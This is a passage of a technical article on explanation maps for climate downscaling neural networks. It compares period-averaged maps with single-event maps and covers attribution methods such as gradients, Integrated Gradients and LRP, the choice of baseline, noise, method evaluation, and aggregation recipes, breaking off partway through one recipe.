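# Explaining climate neural networks: maps averaged over whole periods and maps of single extreme events

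## Neural networks in climate downscaling and the maps that explain them

Climate downscaling produces local, high-resolution climate information from coarse, large-scale data. Since about 2017, a growing number of researchers have used neural networks for this, largely because a trained network runs far faster than a physical simulation. But a network has millions of internal weights, so it is hard to see why it predicts a particular temperature or rainfall total. Researchers therefore draw explanation maps, which show how much each part of the network's input influenced or contributed to one output. They can combine the daily maps from many years to describe the network in general, or they can read the map of a single day, usually one with extreme weather. Researchers disagree about which approach is more informative.

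### Why global models are too coarse

A global climate model (GCM) numerically simulates the atmosphere, the oceans and the sea ice. It divides the globe into cells and computes one value of each variable per cell, and computing power limits how small the cells can be. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical width of a cell at about 130 km. On the Norwegian coast, a cell that wide covers open sea, fjords and mountains, and the model gives one temperature and one rainfall total for all of them. The coarse grid also causes errors in how the model simulates rain. Moist air that runs into a mountain range rises, cools and drops its water on the windward side, and a model whose grid flattens the range produces too little of that rain. Its output is therefore of little help for local planning, such as sizing a storm drain in Bergen.

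The physical remedy is a regional climate model (RCM), which simulates a limited area on a finer grid and takes the weather at its edges from a GCM. CORDEX, the Coordinated Regional Climate Downscaling Experiment, is an international programme that organises such simulations for 14 regions covering most of the Earth's land, typically at 10 to 25 km. Halving the width of the cells can multiply the computation by about ten, so research groups can run only some of the combinations of GCM, RCM and emissions scenario they want. Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Climate Downscaling in CORDEX*, add that the computing requirements make it hard for many regions, particularly in the Global South, to take part.

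The IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary* divides downscaling into two main categories. Dynamical downscaling uses regional models, and statistical downscaling uses observations to establish how large-scale atmospheric variables relate to local ones. Most of the networks whose explanation maps this section discusses do statistical downscaling.

### How a network learns the link

In statistical downscaling, the predictors are the large-scale input variables, and the predictand is the local variable that the method has to produce. *Pre-training for deep statistical climate downscaling* (González-Abad, Iturbide and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, DeepESD, a neural network that Spain uses for its national climate adaptation plan.

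Its predictors come from ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by blending observations with a weather model. For each day the network receives air temperature, humidity and two components of the wind at three heights (roughly 1.5, 3 and 5.5 km), together with the pressure at sea level. These 13 fields cover an area from the Sahara to northern Scandinavia and from the mid-Atlantic to the Balkans. The researchers first coarsen them to cells of 1.5 degrees, so that they resemble the output of a GCM. A separate network predicts each of three variables, daily rainfall, daily minimum temperature and daily maximum temperature, at 21,885 points on a 5 km grid over mainland Spain.

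During training, the network receives the coarse fields of a past day and produces local values. An algorithm compares these with the observed local values and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over thousands of days, the network can turn a coarse weather pattern into a plausible local one. It has no laws of physics built in and learns whatever statistical regularities reduce the error, whether sound or accidental.

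The researchers then replace the reanalysis with the same 13 fields from a GCM's simulation of the future, and the network returns local values for future days. Climate scientists call this approach perfect prognosis because it treats the large-scale predictors as perfect. It assumes that the GCM simulates the large-scale fields realistically, so researchers prefer upper-air variables to surface rainfall, which GCMs reproduce less well. González-Abad, Iturbide and colleagues also adjust the mean and variance of the GCM's fields to match the reanalysis. The approach also assumes that the link between large and local scales will still hold in a warmer climate, which is much harder to check.

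RCM emulation uses similar networks but replaces the observations with the output of a regional climate model (RCM). Since a regional model can simulate the future as well as the past, an emulator can learn from both, but the emulator also inherits the regional model's errors.

### Training, test and application periods

Researchers divide the years in such a study into three periods. The network learns from the training period, which is 1980 to 2010 for the Spanish national data. The researchers hold back the test period, 2011 to 2020, and use it only to score the finished network. The application period is the one for which people want the output, in this case 2071 to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario.

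No observations can exist for the future period to which a downscaling network is applied, so no score can show directly whether it works there. Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues worked around this in a benchmark of 40 downscaling model configurations. They treated a regional model's simulation as reality, which gave them "true" local values for the end of the century too. Models trained only on 1961 to 1980 systematically underestimated the future changes, while those whose training included simulated future years came considerably closer.

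A good score on recent years is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will perform in 2071. González-Abad, Iturbide and colleagues note that a network can score competitively while relying on spurious relationships, which are most harmful when the climate moves outside the range of the training data. To check whether a network has learned the right relationships, a researcher has to find out which inputs it uses.

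### What counts as an extreme day

Climate scientists usually define extremes by rarity. The IPCC's glossary defines an extreme weather event as one below about the 10th or above about the 90th percentile of observations for that place and time of year, and for heavy precipitation it mentions the 95th and 99th percentiles. Daily rainfall exceeds its 95th percentile on about 18 days a year, its 98th on about seven, and its 99th on three or four.

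The amount of rain at a given percentile differs from place to place. *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones* (Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski, 2026) defines heavy rain in Western Norway as a day above the 95th percentile of all days, or 23.2 mm averaged over the region. There were 840 such days between 1979 and 2024. Taking the percentile over rainy days alone would give a higher threshold and fewer events, so the percentile alone does not determine how rare an "extreme" is.

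The rarity of extreme events also limits what a network can learn. A 31-year training period has about 11,300 days, and only about 230 of them are above the 98th percentile at any one place. Rampal, Gutiérrez and colleagues list this shortage of examples among the field's open problems and judge that too little is known about how machine learning performs in extreme weather to draw general conclusions.

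### What an explanation map is

A network might take today's weather fields over Europe and the Atlantic and predict tomorrow's maximum temperature at one grid point near Madrid, say 31 °C. An explanation method applied to the trained network gives a number to each variable in each grid cell of the input. Plotted with one panel per variable, these numbers form the explanation map of that one temperature. The panel for air temperature might show a bright patch south of Madrid, where the wind is about to carry warm air north, and nothing over Scandinavia. A meteorologist would find that reasonable, but a bright patch over Finland would suggest that the network had fitted a coincidence in its training data. A downscaling network differs only in that its output is for the same day as its input.

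The map describes the network, so the bright patch south of Madrid is evidence only that the network's output depended on the values there. Warm air in that area may well have caused the heat, but the map does not show this. The map's numbers also mean different things in different methods. Some methods measure sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Others measure contribution, which is the share of the output that the method assigns to each input. Researchers call the results "saliency maps" or "relevance maps", often without much attention to the difference.

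Each map is for one output on one day, so the 21,885 grid points for Spanish rainfall would give about 80 million maps over the ten-year test period. Researchers have to reduce that number by averaging the maps or selecting a few.

### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

Computer scientists call an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of the model's general behaviour global. These terms can be confusing in climate science because they don't refer to geography. An explanation of one day's output is local even if the map covers the whole planet.

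The same technique can produce both kinds of map. *From Black Box to Insight* (2025), a paper on explainable AI for extreme events, gives the example of SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. Climate scientists use SHAP for both local and global explanation, depending on what they do with the individual explanations. SHAP is a post-hoc method, meaning that researchers apply it to a network after training, without changing the network. The paper finds that most studies of extreme weather prediction favour post-hoc methods.

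A simple linear model has the same sensitivity map every day because, for example, each extra gram of humidity over the Mediterranean always adds the same amount of rain in Barcelona. One day's map therefore describes the whole model, and the distinction between averaged and single-event maps hardly matters. In a neural network, humidity over the Mediterranean may have a large effect on the output when the wind blows onshore and almost none when it blows from inland. The maps then change with the weather, and a researcher has to decide which of them represent the network.

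A single-event map is a local explanation of one output on one day, usually the day of an extreme. A period-averaged map is the average of such daily maps over a whole period, which gives a global explanation. A composite falls between the two and averages the maps from only those days that share some property, such as heavy rain.

### The two positions

José González-Abad, Jorge Baño-Medina and José Manuel Gutiérrez, three downscaling researchers in Santander, Spain, tested explanation methods on two downscaling networks of different complexity over North America in *Testing Interpretability Techniques for Deep Statistical Climate Downscaling* (2022). In *Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* (2023), they compared several networks from the literature on one task, downscaling temperature. They noted that other researchers had used such methods to explain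 particular extreme events, and chose instead to study the networks' overall behaviour over a whole period.

Maps averaged over a whole period suit the task of choosing a network for decades of climate projections because they show how the network usually behaves, while the map of one storm could be unrepresentative. The comparison also raised the concern that networks with very many weights may learn spurious relationships, which ordinary scores do not measure.

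Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski object to this kind of summary. They write that most approaches rely on spatial aggregates or composites that "do not reveal the physical basis of individual predictions". Their network takes fields of wind and pressure and gives the probability of heavy rain in Western Norway on the same day and on each of the next six. This task differs from downscaling, but the objection applies to any network whose maps researchers average.

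Their argument depends on whether the weather feature stays in one place. Earlier work had checked networks that predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, by looking for high relevance in that region. That is a fair test, since El Niño always happens there. But the cyclones that bring heavy rain to Norway form, travel and die along a track thousands of kilometres long. Averaging the maps for many cyclones gives a broad smear across the North Atlantic, and a similar smear could result if the network had relied on the wrong storm on many of those days. They argue that an averaged map can show that a network draws on a plausible region, but not whether any given prediction rests on the right process. They therefore matched each prediction to a tracked storm and in most cases, at least for same-day predictions, found a cyclone where the relevance was high.

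How much the two positions conflict depends on the network. If the network uses much the same relationship every day, the averaged map describes each day fairly well. If it uses a different relationship on a few stormy days, the averaged map may describe those days badly, and they may be the days people care about most. Nobody can tell which case applies from the averaged map alone, or from a map of a single storm, which does not show how often the network behaves that way.

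González-Abad has since moved towards using both kinds of map. In the 2026 work on Spain, he and his colleagues average maps over the test period and also examine individual days of extreme rain. They regard checking the maps against the weather processes behind such events as a more demanding test than ranking the predictors a network relies on.

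## How the explanation of a single day is computed, and how far to trust it

Period-averaged maps and single-event maps both start from an explanation of one network output on one day. The researcher chooses the output, a method and usually a reference to compare the day with. Each choice can change the map considerably, even for the same network and weather. Researchers rarely have a correct map to check the result against.

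### From one output to one map

An explanation method needs a single number to explain, but a weather or downscaling network predicts a whole field. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) reduce the field to one number for a regional weather network with 21 variables. They choose one input variable, such as the west-to-east wind about 10 km up, and one output variable, such as rain. They average the predicted rain over a box around Paris, then compute how that average depends on the wind in each cell of the input grid.

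The last step uses backpropagation, the same procedure used in training. In training, it starts from the output and works out, layer by layer, how each weight affected it. To explain a prediction, the researcher keeps the weights fixed and continues the calculation back to the input fields. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, obtains the gradients for all requested variables in one backward pass. For the Spanish downscaling network, one pass would yield 13 panels, one for each input field.

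The choice between one grid point and a box matters because the gradient of a box mean is the mean of the gradients at the points in the box. The map for a box is therefore already an average, even on a single day. If a west wind brings rain to one side of a mountain range and dries out the other, the map for a box that covers both sides could show almost no influence of the wind, because the opposite effects cancel.

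### Four methods and their formulas

Let $x_i$ be the value of one variable in one input cell, and $f(x)$ the chosen output. The plain gradient, which many papers call saliency, is the derivative

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

It measures the output's sensitivity to this one value, for example in millimetres of rain per extra gram of humidity. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that meteorologists have long computed the same quantity from physical weather models. To do this, meteorologists use an adjoint model, a companion program that traces a forecast's sensitivity back to the initial conditions.

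Input times gradient multiplies the derivative by the input value:

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Input times gradient multiplies each cell's input value by the derivative of the output with respect to that value, to measure the cell's contribution to the output. In a linear model without a constant term, these products add up exactly to the output, but in a neural network they may not, because the derivative changes with the input. Suppose a network's predicted rainfall for Barcelona rises by 2 mm per gram of humidity up to 8 grams and stays at 16 mm beyond that. On a day with 10 grams, the gradient is zero, so input times gradient is also zero, even though humidity produced all 16 mm of the predicted rain.

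Integrated Gradients (IG) avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input, in $m$ small steps:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left. \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right|_{x' + \frac{j}{m}(x - x')}$$

In the Barcelona example, with a baseline of zero humidity, the gradient is 2 for the first 80% of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 1.6, and multiplying it by 10 grams gives 16 mm, the whole output. The IG values of the input cells always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness.

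Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not use derivatives. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, introduced it to their field. The researcher feeds one day into the trained network, keeps the output value and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the input. Under the epsilon rule, neuron $j$ receives

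$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}} \, R_k, \qquad z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation that day, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$ above, and $R_k$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ has to pass down. If neuron $k$ holds a relevance of 8 and received signals of 3 and 1 from two neurons below, those neurons get about 6 and 2. The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from exploding when the signals nearly cancel. LRP suits the question of which inputs the network drew on to reach this particular output value.

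The epsilon rule is close to input times gradient in networks of rectifiers (ReLU), which output zero for negative signals and pass positive ones on unchanged. Other LRP rules behave differently. For example, the α1β0 rule follows only the positive signals, which gives smoother maps but can fail to distinguish inputs that raised the output from those that lowered it.

The difference between sensitivity and contribution has large practical effects. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each. They computed an output from each map as a sum of one nonlinear term per grid point, so they knew every point's true contribution. A network trained on these data explained 99% of the variance. Across 100,000 test maps, the plain gradient had an average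 correlation of about zero with the true contributions, while input times gradient, IG and a close relative of the epsilon rule reached about 0.8. The gradient is still useful for showing sensitivity, but a reader who takes a gradient map as a map of contributions will be wrong about where the output came from.

### What the day is compared with

Even in a linear model, each contribution is relative to a baseline. If the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the contribution of cell $i$ is $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the cell's baseline value. This equals $w_i x_i$ only when the baseline is zero. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) noted that climate researchers typically did not discuss this choice, and showed how much explanations depend on it.

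Researchers trained a small network on 70 climate simulations that differ only in their natural variability. Its input is one year's global temperature map from one simulation, and its output is that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. Averaging isolates the warming caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. On ten held-out simulations, the network's average error was about 0.07 °C. The researchers then used four baselines to explain its prediction of 15.4 °C for the 2022 map from one simulation.

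| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | The belt from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

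With the zero baseline, the map shows why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the warm tropics dominate it. With the 1850–1880 baseline, it shows why 2022 is warmer than the nineteenth century, and the Himalayas stand out while the tropics fade. The far north contributes little to that map despite its strong warming, perhaps because temperatures there vary so much from year to year that they indicate little about the global trend. The simulation had a strong El Niño pattern in 2025, but the map comparing 2022 with 2025 does not highlight the tropical Pacific, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore El Niño when estimating long-term warming. A second attribution method, Deep SHAP, gave almost identical maps whenever it used the same baseline.

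A common baseline for explaining an extreme day is the climatological mean, the long-term average of each input field. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based Earth-system models, uses it for integrated gradients (IG). Positive values then mark features that push the prediction above the output for average conditions, and negative values mark features that push it below. The map shows why this day differs from a normal one, which is usually what people want to know about a flood or a heatwave.

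Even so, the average state has drawbacks. Averaging thousands of days smooths out storms and fronts, so the baseline is a day that never occurs, and the rainfall the network predicts for it may differ from the average rainfall. If the baseline is the annual mean, the map of a July heatwave partly explains why July is warmer than January. Removing this effect requires a baseline for that time of year. Higgs and colleagues suggest using realistic states instead, such as an observed day with similar large-scale conditions. With that baseline, a researcher could ask why one storm flooded a valley when a similar storm did not.

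Methods that do not require the user to choose a baseline still have an implicit one. Input times gradient uses a baseline of zero, and the epsilon rule approximately does too. Researchers often standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes zero the climatological mean. A humidity value that is average on the day of a flood then receives no relevance, no matter how much the flood depended on it.

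Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, showed this with a network that classified images by whether circular or square frames covered more of the area. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that all its predictions stayed the same. The gradient maps did not change, but the maps from input times gradient, IG with a zero baseline and most LRP rules changed completely. In these maps, the frames received no relevance because their pixels were now zero.

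### Why single maps are noisy

A gradient map for one day is often speckled, with positive and negative values side by side. This is partly because a small change in the input can switch some of the network's rectifiers on or off, which makes the gradient jump. Networks with more layers have more of these switches between input and output.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) named this effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* and calculated how strongly the gradients at two different inputs correlate. In a plain network the correlation is $1/2^L$ for a unit $L$ layers below the output, or about 0.001 for ten layers, so the gradients in deep networks resemble white noise. In residual networks, where shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, so the gradients keep much more structure. The calculation applies to networks before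 training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

In their 2022 comparison of methods, Mamalakis and colleagues also trained a network to count atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapour, in daily maps of wind and moisture. This network had almost twice as many layers as the one for circles and squares. On a day with two atmospheric rivers, the explanation maps from the gradient, input times gradient and IG were too noisy to interpret, while Deep SHAP and a combination of two LRP rules picked out the wind patterns that belonged to the two rivers. The network classified only 62% of its test samples correctly, so it may have learned a rather erratic rule, but the example illustrates how much the choice of method matters for a deep network.

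The gradient is exact, so the speckle is not a calculation error. The gradient describes how the network responds to a tiny change at that point, but it may be a poor guide to how the network responds to changes of the size that occur in real weather, which are the ones that interest meteorologists.

A popular remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradient maps. Essafouri and colleagues found that this works less well for weather than for photographs. In their network, noise that changed the prediction by only about 1% visibly moved the highlighted features, so averaging the maps blurred them. They propose averaging the positions of the features instead, using a technique from optimal transport. The exact position of a bright patch on a single-event map may therefore be less certain than it looks.

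### Ranking methods without a correct answer

When two methods disagree about the same day, a researcher usually has no known correct explanation to check them against. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such disagreement from a network that estimates the decade from a global map of annual temperature. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and an LRP rule produced maps that both looked plausible but assigned opposite signs to some of the same areas.

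Bommer and colleagues therefore scored nine or more methods on five properties that a good explanation should have:

- Robustness: the map changes little when someone adds slight noise to the input.
- Faithfulness: masking the cells with the highest values changes the prediction.
- Complexity: the map concentrates on a few important features.
- Localisation: the highest values fall in a region that experts consider important, in this case the North Atlantic.
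- Randomisation: the map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights.

Bommer and colleagues converted each result into a skill score, which is 0 for a map of random numbers and 1 for a perfect result. For a simple fully connected network, all the methods were similarly robust, with scores of 0.85 to 0.93. Input times gradient, IG and LRP's z-rule, which is the epsilon rule without the $\epsilon$, were the most faithful, with scores of up to about 0.6. The gradient and its variants scored worse on faithfulness but better on randomisation. For a convolutional network trained on the same task, the rankings for robustness, complexity and localisation changed. Bommer and colleagues advise researchers to decide which properties matter for their problem, score the methods on their own network and then choose. For their simple network they chose the z-rule, and suggested adding a gradient-based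 map because it could reveal other aspects of the network.

These scores can rule out poor methods, but they do not identify a correct map. The combined LRP rule came closest to the true answer in the test with circles and squares, yet it had low faithfulness on Bommer and colleagues' convolutional network, so a ranking from one task may not hold for another. Higgs and colleagues add that the properties these scores measure may not suit the atmosphere. Near a tipping point, a tiny change in the weather should alter the outcome, so a map that changes with it may be right. The faithfulness test replaces some cells but not their neighbours, which creates weather that could not occur and was not in the network's training data.

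### A test against known equations

Higgs and colleagues found a case in which they could calculate the right answers. The Lorenz-63 system, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, is a drastic simplification of convection, the circulation in a fluid heated from below. It has only three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

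With the usual constants ($\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$, $\beta = 8/3$), the state traces a butterfly shape, circling in one wing, or lobe, for a while before crossing to the other. Two nearly identical starting points stay close together within a lobe, but in the corridor between the lobes they can end up on opposite sides. This makes the system a standard model of unpredictable weather.

The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, or 25 steps of the ordinary simulation. Its R² on held-out data was 0.9999, almost perfect by the usual standard. They explained its forecasts with seven methods: the gradient, input times gradient, three LRP rules, IG and exact SHAP values.

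The researchers derived the reference answers from the Lorenz equations, without using the network. They used the tangent-linear model, which gives the true derivative of each forecast variable with respect to each starting value. These derivatives served as the reference for the gradient. Multiplying them by the state gave a reference for input times gradient and LRP, and averaging them along a path from a baseline gave a reference for IG and SHAP.

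The methods fell into three families, and each family agreed best with its own reference. The strengths of influence in a method's map correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with its family's reference (except for LRP's α1β0 rule) and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference built for another family. The gradient's signed values were almost uncorrelated with those of input times gradient and LRP. All seven methods explained the same network at the same points, so these gaps reflect differences in what the methods measure rather than errors. The gradient measures sensitivity, input times gradient and LRP measure contributions relative to a built-in reference, and IG and SHAP measure contributions relative to a baseline that the user selects. The α1β0 rule agreed less well with its own family, correlating at 0.68 with input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two LRP rules.

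Second, the explanations agreed worst with the references in the stable lobes, where the network's forecast errors were smallest. They agreed better in the unstable corridor, where the forecasts were less accurate.

Higgs and colleagues explain this by how much small differences matter in each region. Small differences grow quickly in the corridor, so a network with the wrong sensitivities there would soon forecast badly, and training corrects it. In the lobes, they barely matter, and many wrong sensitivities produce equally good forecasts. Training scores only the forecast, so it doesn't correct these sensitivities.

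This result needs caution for two reasons. Instability was only weakly linked to forecast error (rank correlation 0.23), but much more strongly linked to better agreement for six of the seven methods (0.46 to 0.80 in absolute value). The measure of agreement also compares the direction of two sets of numbers, and high agreement is probably easier to reach where one direction of growth dominates, so some of the pattern may come from the measure. It would also be wrong to infer that maps of extreme days are especially reliable, because the network saw the unstable corridor of the Lorenz system often in training, whereas a downscaling network has seen very few extreme days.

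### How far three variables can speak for a climate model

Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case because they knew its equations exactly and could chart every state the system visits. A downscaling network has thousands of inputs, and neighbouring cells carry nearly the same information, so the network can shift its reliance from one cell to the next without losing skill. Coarse fields also don't fully determine the rain at one point, so no equation exists from which to derive the correct explanation map.

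The distinction between the three families applies to any network because it follows from the formulas. The Lorenz result also shows that a network can make near-perfect forecasts and still have wrong sensitivities. It cannot show how large these errors are in a climate network or on which days they are worst.

An experiment with a larger system suggests that the problem persists. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, simulated full two-dimensional convection, the process that Lorenz had reduced to three variables. They trained four types of network on the same simulations and compared their gradients with those of a matching adjoint model. All four forecast well, with average errors below about 12% over 100 steps. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern as the adjoint and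 0 means no resemblance, their gradient maps scored about 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The second-best and worst forecasters both scored about 0.3.

Chen and colleagues also changed the starting conditions slightly and reran each network. The forecasts changed roughly as the network's gradients predicted, so the explanation maps described the networks accurately, but the networks had learned some of the physics incorrectly.

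Evidence from full weather models is mixed. According to a review by Higgs and colleagues, Tian and colleagues found that GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather network, overestimated the influence of moisture roughly tenfold compared with a physical model. However, a study of the cyclone Xynthia found a close match between a different network and a physical model.

Where no adjoint model exists, Chen and colleagues recommend indirect checks, which they tried on a network that predicts El Niño. They tested whether the sensitivities were consistent across many events, whether changing the input had the predicted effect, and whether the highlighted regions matched the known precursors of El Niño. The network passed all three tests. Researchers can test a downscaling network the same way. If the map of a flood highlights humidity over the western Mediterranean, they can lower the humidity there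 and run the network again to see whether the predicted rain changes.

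## How daily maps are combined into one map for a period

Researchers make one map for a whole period by adding up or averaging the daily explanation maps of all target locations. They usually rescale each map and delete its smallest values first. Different choices in these steps can change how the same network's inputs are ranked.

### A recipe designed for downscaling

González-Abad, Baño-Medina and Gutiérrez set out a recipe in *Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* that later downscaling studies have reused. It starts from Integrated Gradients (IG). An input here means one variable in one coarse grid cell, such as the humidity over Texas. Let $R_{t,h,i}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to the output at target location $h$ on day $t$. The researchers then proceed as follows:

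1. Compute the IG map for one day and one target location.
2. Take the absolute value of every number in the map, so that an input that lowered the temperature by 2 °C counts as much as one that raised it by 2 °C.
3. Divide by the largest value in that map, so that the most influential input gets a value of 1:

$$N_{t,h,i} = \frac{|R_{t,h,i}|}{\max_j |R_{t,h,j}|}$$

4. Remove every value below 0.1 by treating it as zero. Call the result $S_{t,h,i}$.
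5. Repeat this for all days and target locations, and combine the results.

They combine the results in two ways. The Aggregated Saliency Map (ASM) adds up the influence of each input over all target locations and then over the days:

$$\mathrm{ASM}_i = \sum_t \sum_h S_{t,h,i}$$

The ASM has the same shape as the network's input, with one panel per variable on the coarse grid. A high value means the variable in that cell strongly influenced many target locations on many days. In 2023 the researchers called it the "Accumulated" Saliency Map.

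An input's ASM value also depends on how many target locations lie near it. In the Spanish network, one coarse cell over the interior covers roughly 850 points of the 5 km grid, while a cell over the open Atlantic covers none. Even if every point depended only on the cell above it, the ASM would be high inland and zero over the ocean. The edge of a bright area may therefore reflect only the position of the coastline.

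The Saliency Dispersion Map (SDM) has the same shape as the network's output, with one value for each target location. It multiplies each input's influence by its distance from the target location:

$$\mathrm{SDM}_h = \sum_t \sum_i d(h,i) \, S_{t,h,i}$$

Here $d(h,i)$ is the great-circle distance, the shortest route over the Earth's surface. The researchers calculate it with the haversine formula, which takes the latitudes $\varphi$ and longitudes $\lambda$ of the two points and the Earth's radius $r$:

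$$d = 2r \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_i - \varphi_h}{2} + \cos\varphi_h \cos\varphi_i \sin^2\frac{\lambda_i - \lambda_h}{2}}$$

Counting grid cells would be simpler but misleading over a region as large as North America, because one degree of longitude spans about 96 km at 30°N and only 56 km at 60°N.

A high SDM value can mean that a location's influential inputs lie far away, which is a warning sign for daily temperature because a place's temperature depends mostly on the air near it that day. But a plain weighted sum also grows when a location has more influential inputs, even if they are no further away. Dividing the weighted sum by the unweighted sum would give an average distance in kilometres.

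The SDM is very sensitive to weak, distant values. For example, an input with a value of 1 that is 100 km from a location adds 100 to that location's sum, while an input with a value of 0.2 at 2,000 km adds 400. Without the cut at 0.1, 100 cells of faint speckle, each with a value of 0.05 at 3,000 km, would add 15,000, and the SDM would mostly measure noise.

The three researchers do not specify whether they sum or average the daily maps. The pattern is the same either way, because the two versions differ only by a constant factor. The choice matters for comparing periods of different lengths, since a sum over 30 years is about three times as large as a sum over 10. González-Abad published the code as *jgonzalezab/XAI-metrics-North-America* (2023), so other researchers can check such details.

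### Later changes to the recipe

In their 2026 work on Spain, González-Abad and colleagues kept the scaling and the cut but replaced IG with the plain gradient. The ASM therefore measures sensitivity there, while in 2023 it measured contribution, so the ASMs of the two studies should not be compared directly. The plain gradient also takes less computation, because it needs one backward pass per map, while IG needs one for each step along its path.

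They also added up all the cells in each panel of the ASM to get a single number per variable. The resulting bar chart has 13 bars in place of 13 maps and shows which variables matter, but not where.

Two networks with different target locations are hard to compare using the ASM because it is a sum over target locations. To compare the national network with networks for 110 rain gauges in Catalonia, González-Abad and colleagues computed the national network's ASM only from the grid points closest to the gauges. They also averaged maps for a single gauge, for gauges less than 20 km from the coast, and for gauges more than 150 km from the coast. These averages keep some of the geographical detail that a sum over all locations loses.

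### Dropping the signs

For contributions, taking the absolute value before averaging is almost unavoidable. *CIMLA* (2023), which presents a method for inferring causal networks from data, explains how to combine many explanations using the simplest case, a linear model with independent inputs and the average input as the baseline. In this model, input $i$ contributes $w_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, its coefficient times its departure from the long-term mean. Positive and negative departures cancel over a long period, so the average contribution of every input is zero. A signed average would therefore give a blank map even if one input largely determined the output.

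By contrast, the plain gradient in the same linear model equals $w_i$ every day, so its signed average is also $w_i$. Whether a signed average is useful therefore depends on the explanation method.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both orders of averaging and taking the absolute value, as complementary scores for selecting inputs:

$$\left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} R_{t,i} \right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} |R_{t,i}|$$

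Effects of opposite sign on different days cancel out in the left-hand score, whereas the right-hand score is high for any input that has a large effect in either direction. An input that adds 3 mm of rain on one day and removes 3 mm on the next scores 0 on the left and 3 on the right.

*CIMLA* uses a third option, the root mean square, which squares the contributions, averages them and takes the square root. For a linear model whose inputs all have a variance of 1, this equals $|w_i|$, the usual measure of importance. If the inputs also follow a bell curve, the mean absolute value is about $0.8\,|w_i|$, so both methods rank the inputs in the same order. The rankings can differ when the inputs have differently shaped distributions, because squaring gives more weight to days with large contributions.

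Without signs, a map may show that the pressure west of Portugal matters for rain in Galicia, but not whether lower pressure there brings more or less rain. Higgs and colleagues point out that researchers who keep the signs can test such a relationship directly. They can intensify a low-pressure system that the map highlights and check whether the network's surface winds strengthen, as they should.

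Taking absolute values this early also takes a lot of computation, because researchers have to compute a separate map for each target location. A single backward pass from the sum of all outputs would let opposite effects cancel, as they can when a researcher explains the average over a box. Higgs and colleagues computed a separate map for each of the three variables of the Lorenz system, and note that this requires a lot of computation for large systems.

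Taking absolute values stops noise from averaging out. If a cell's value is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, its signed average over 1,000 days is typically about 0.03, but its average absolute value is about 0.8. Speckle that would mostly disappear from a signed average therefore remains as a uniform haze, which is one reason recipes include a cut. The cut removes only faint speckle, so it may be better to choose an explanation method that produces less noise, such as the combined LRP rule that Mamalakis and colleagues found to be smoother than IG.

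### Percentages for a regional-model emulator

Baño-Medina, Iturbide and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections*, used a different recipe for networks that imitate a regional climate model over the Alps. The networks predict daily temperature at 8,836 points from 14 variables on a grid of 10 by 13 cells, or 1,820 input values. For each day and target location, the researchers again start from IG and take absolute values. Then they:

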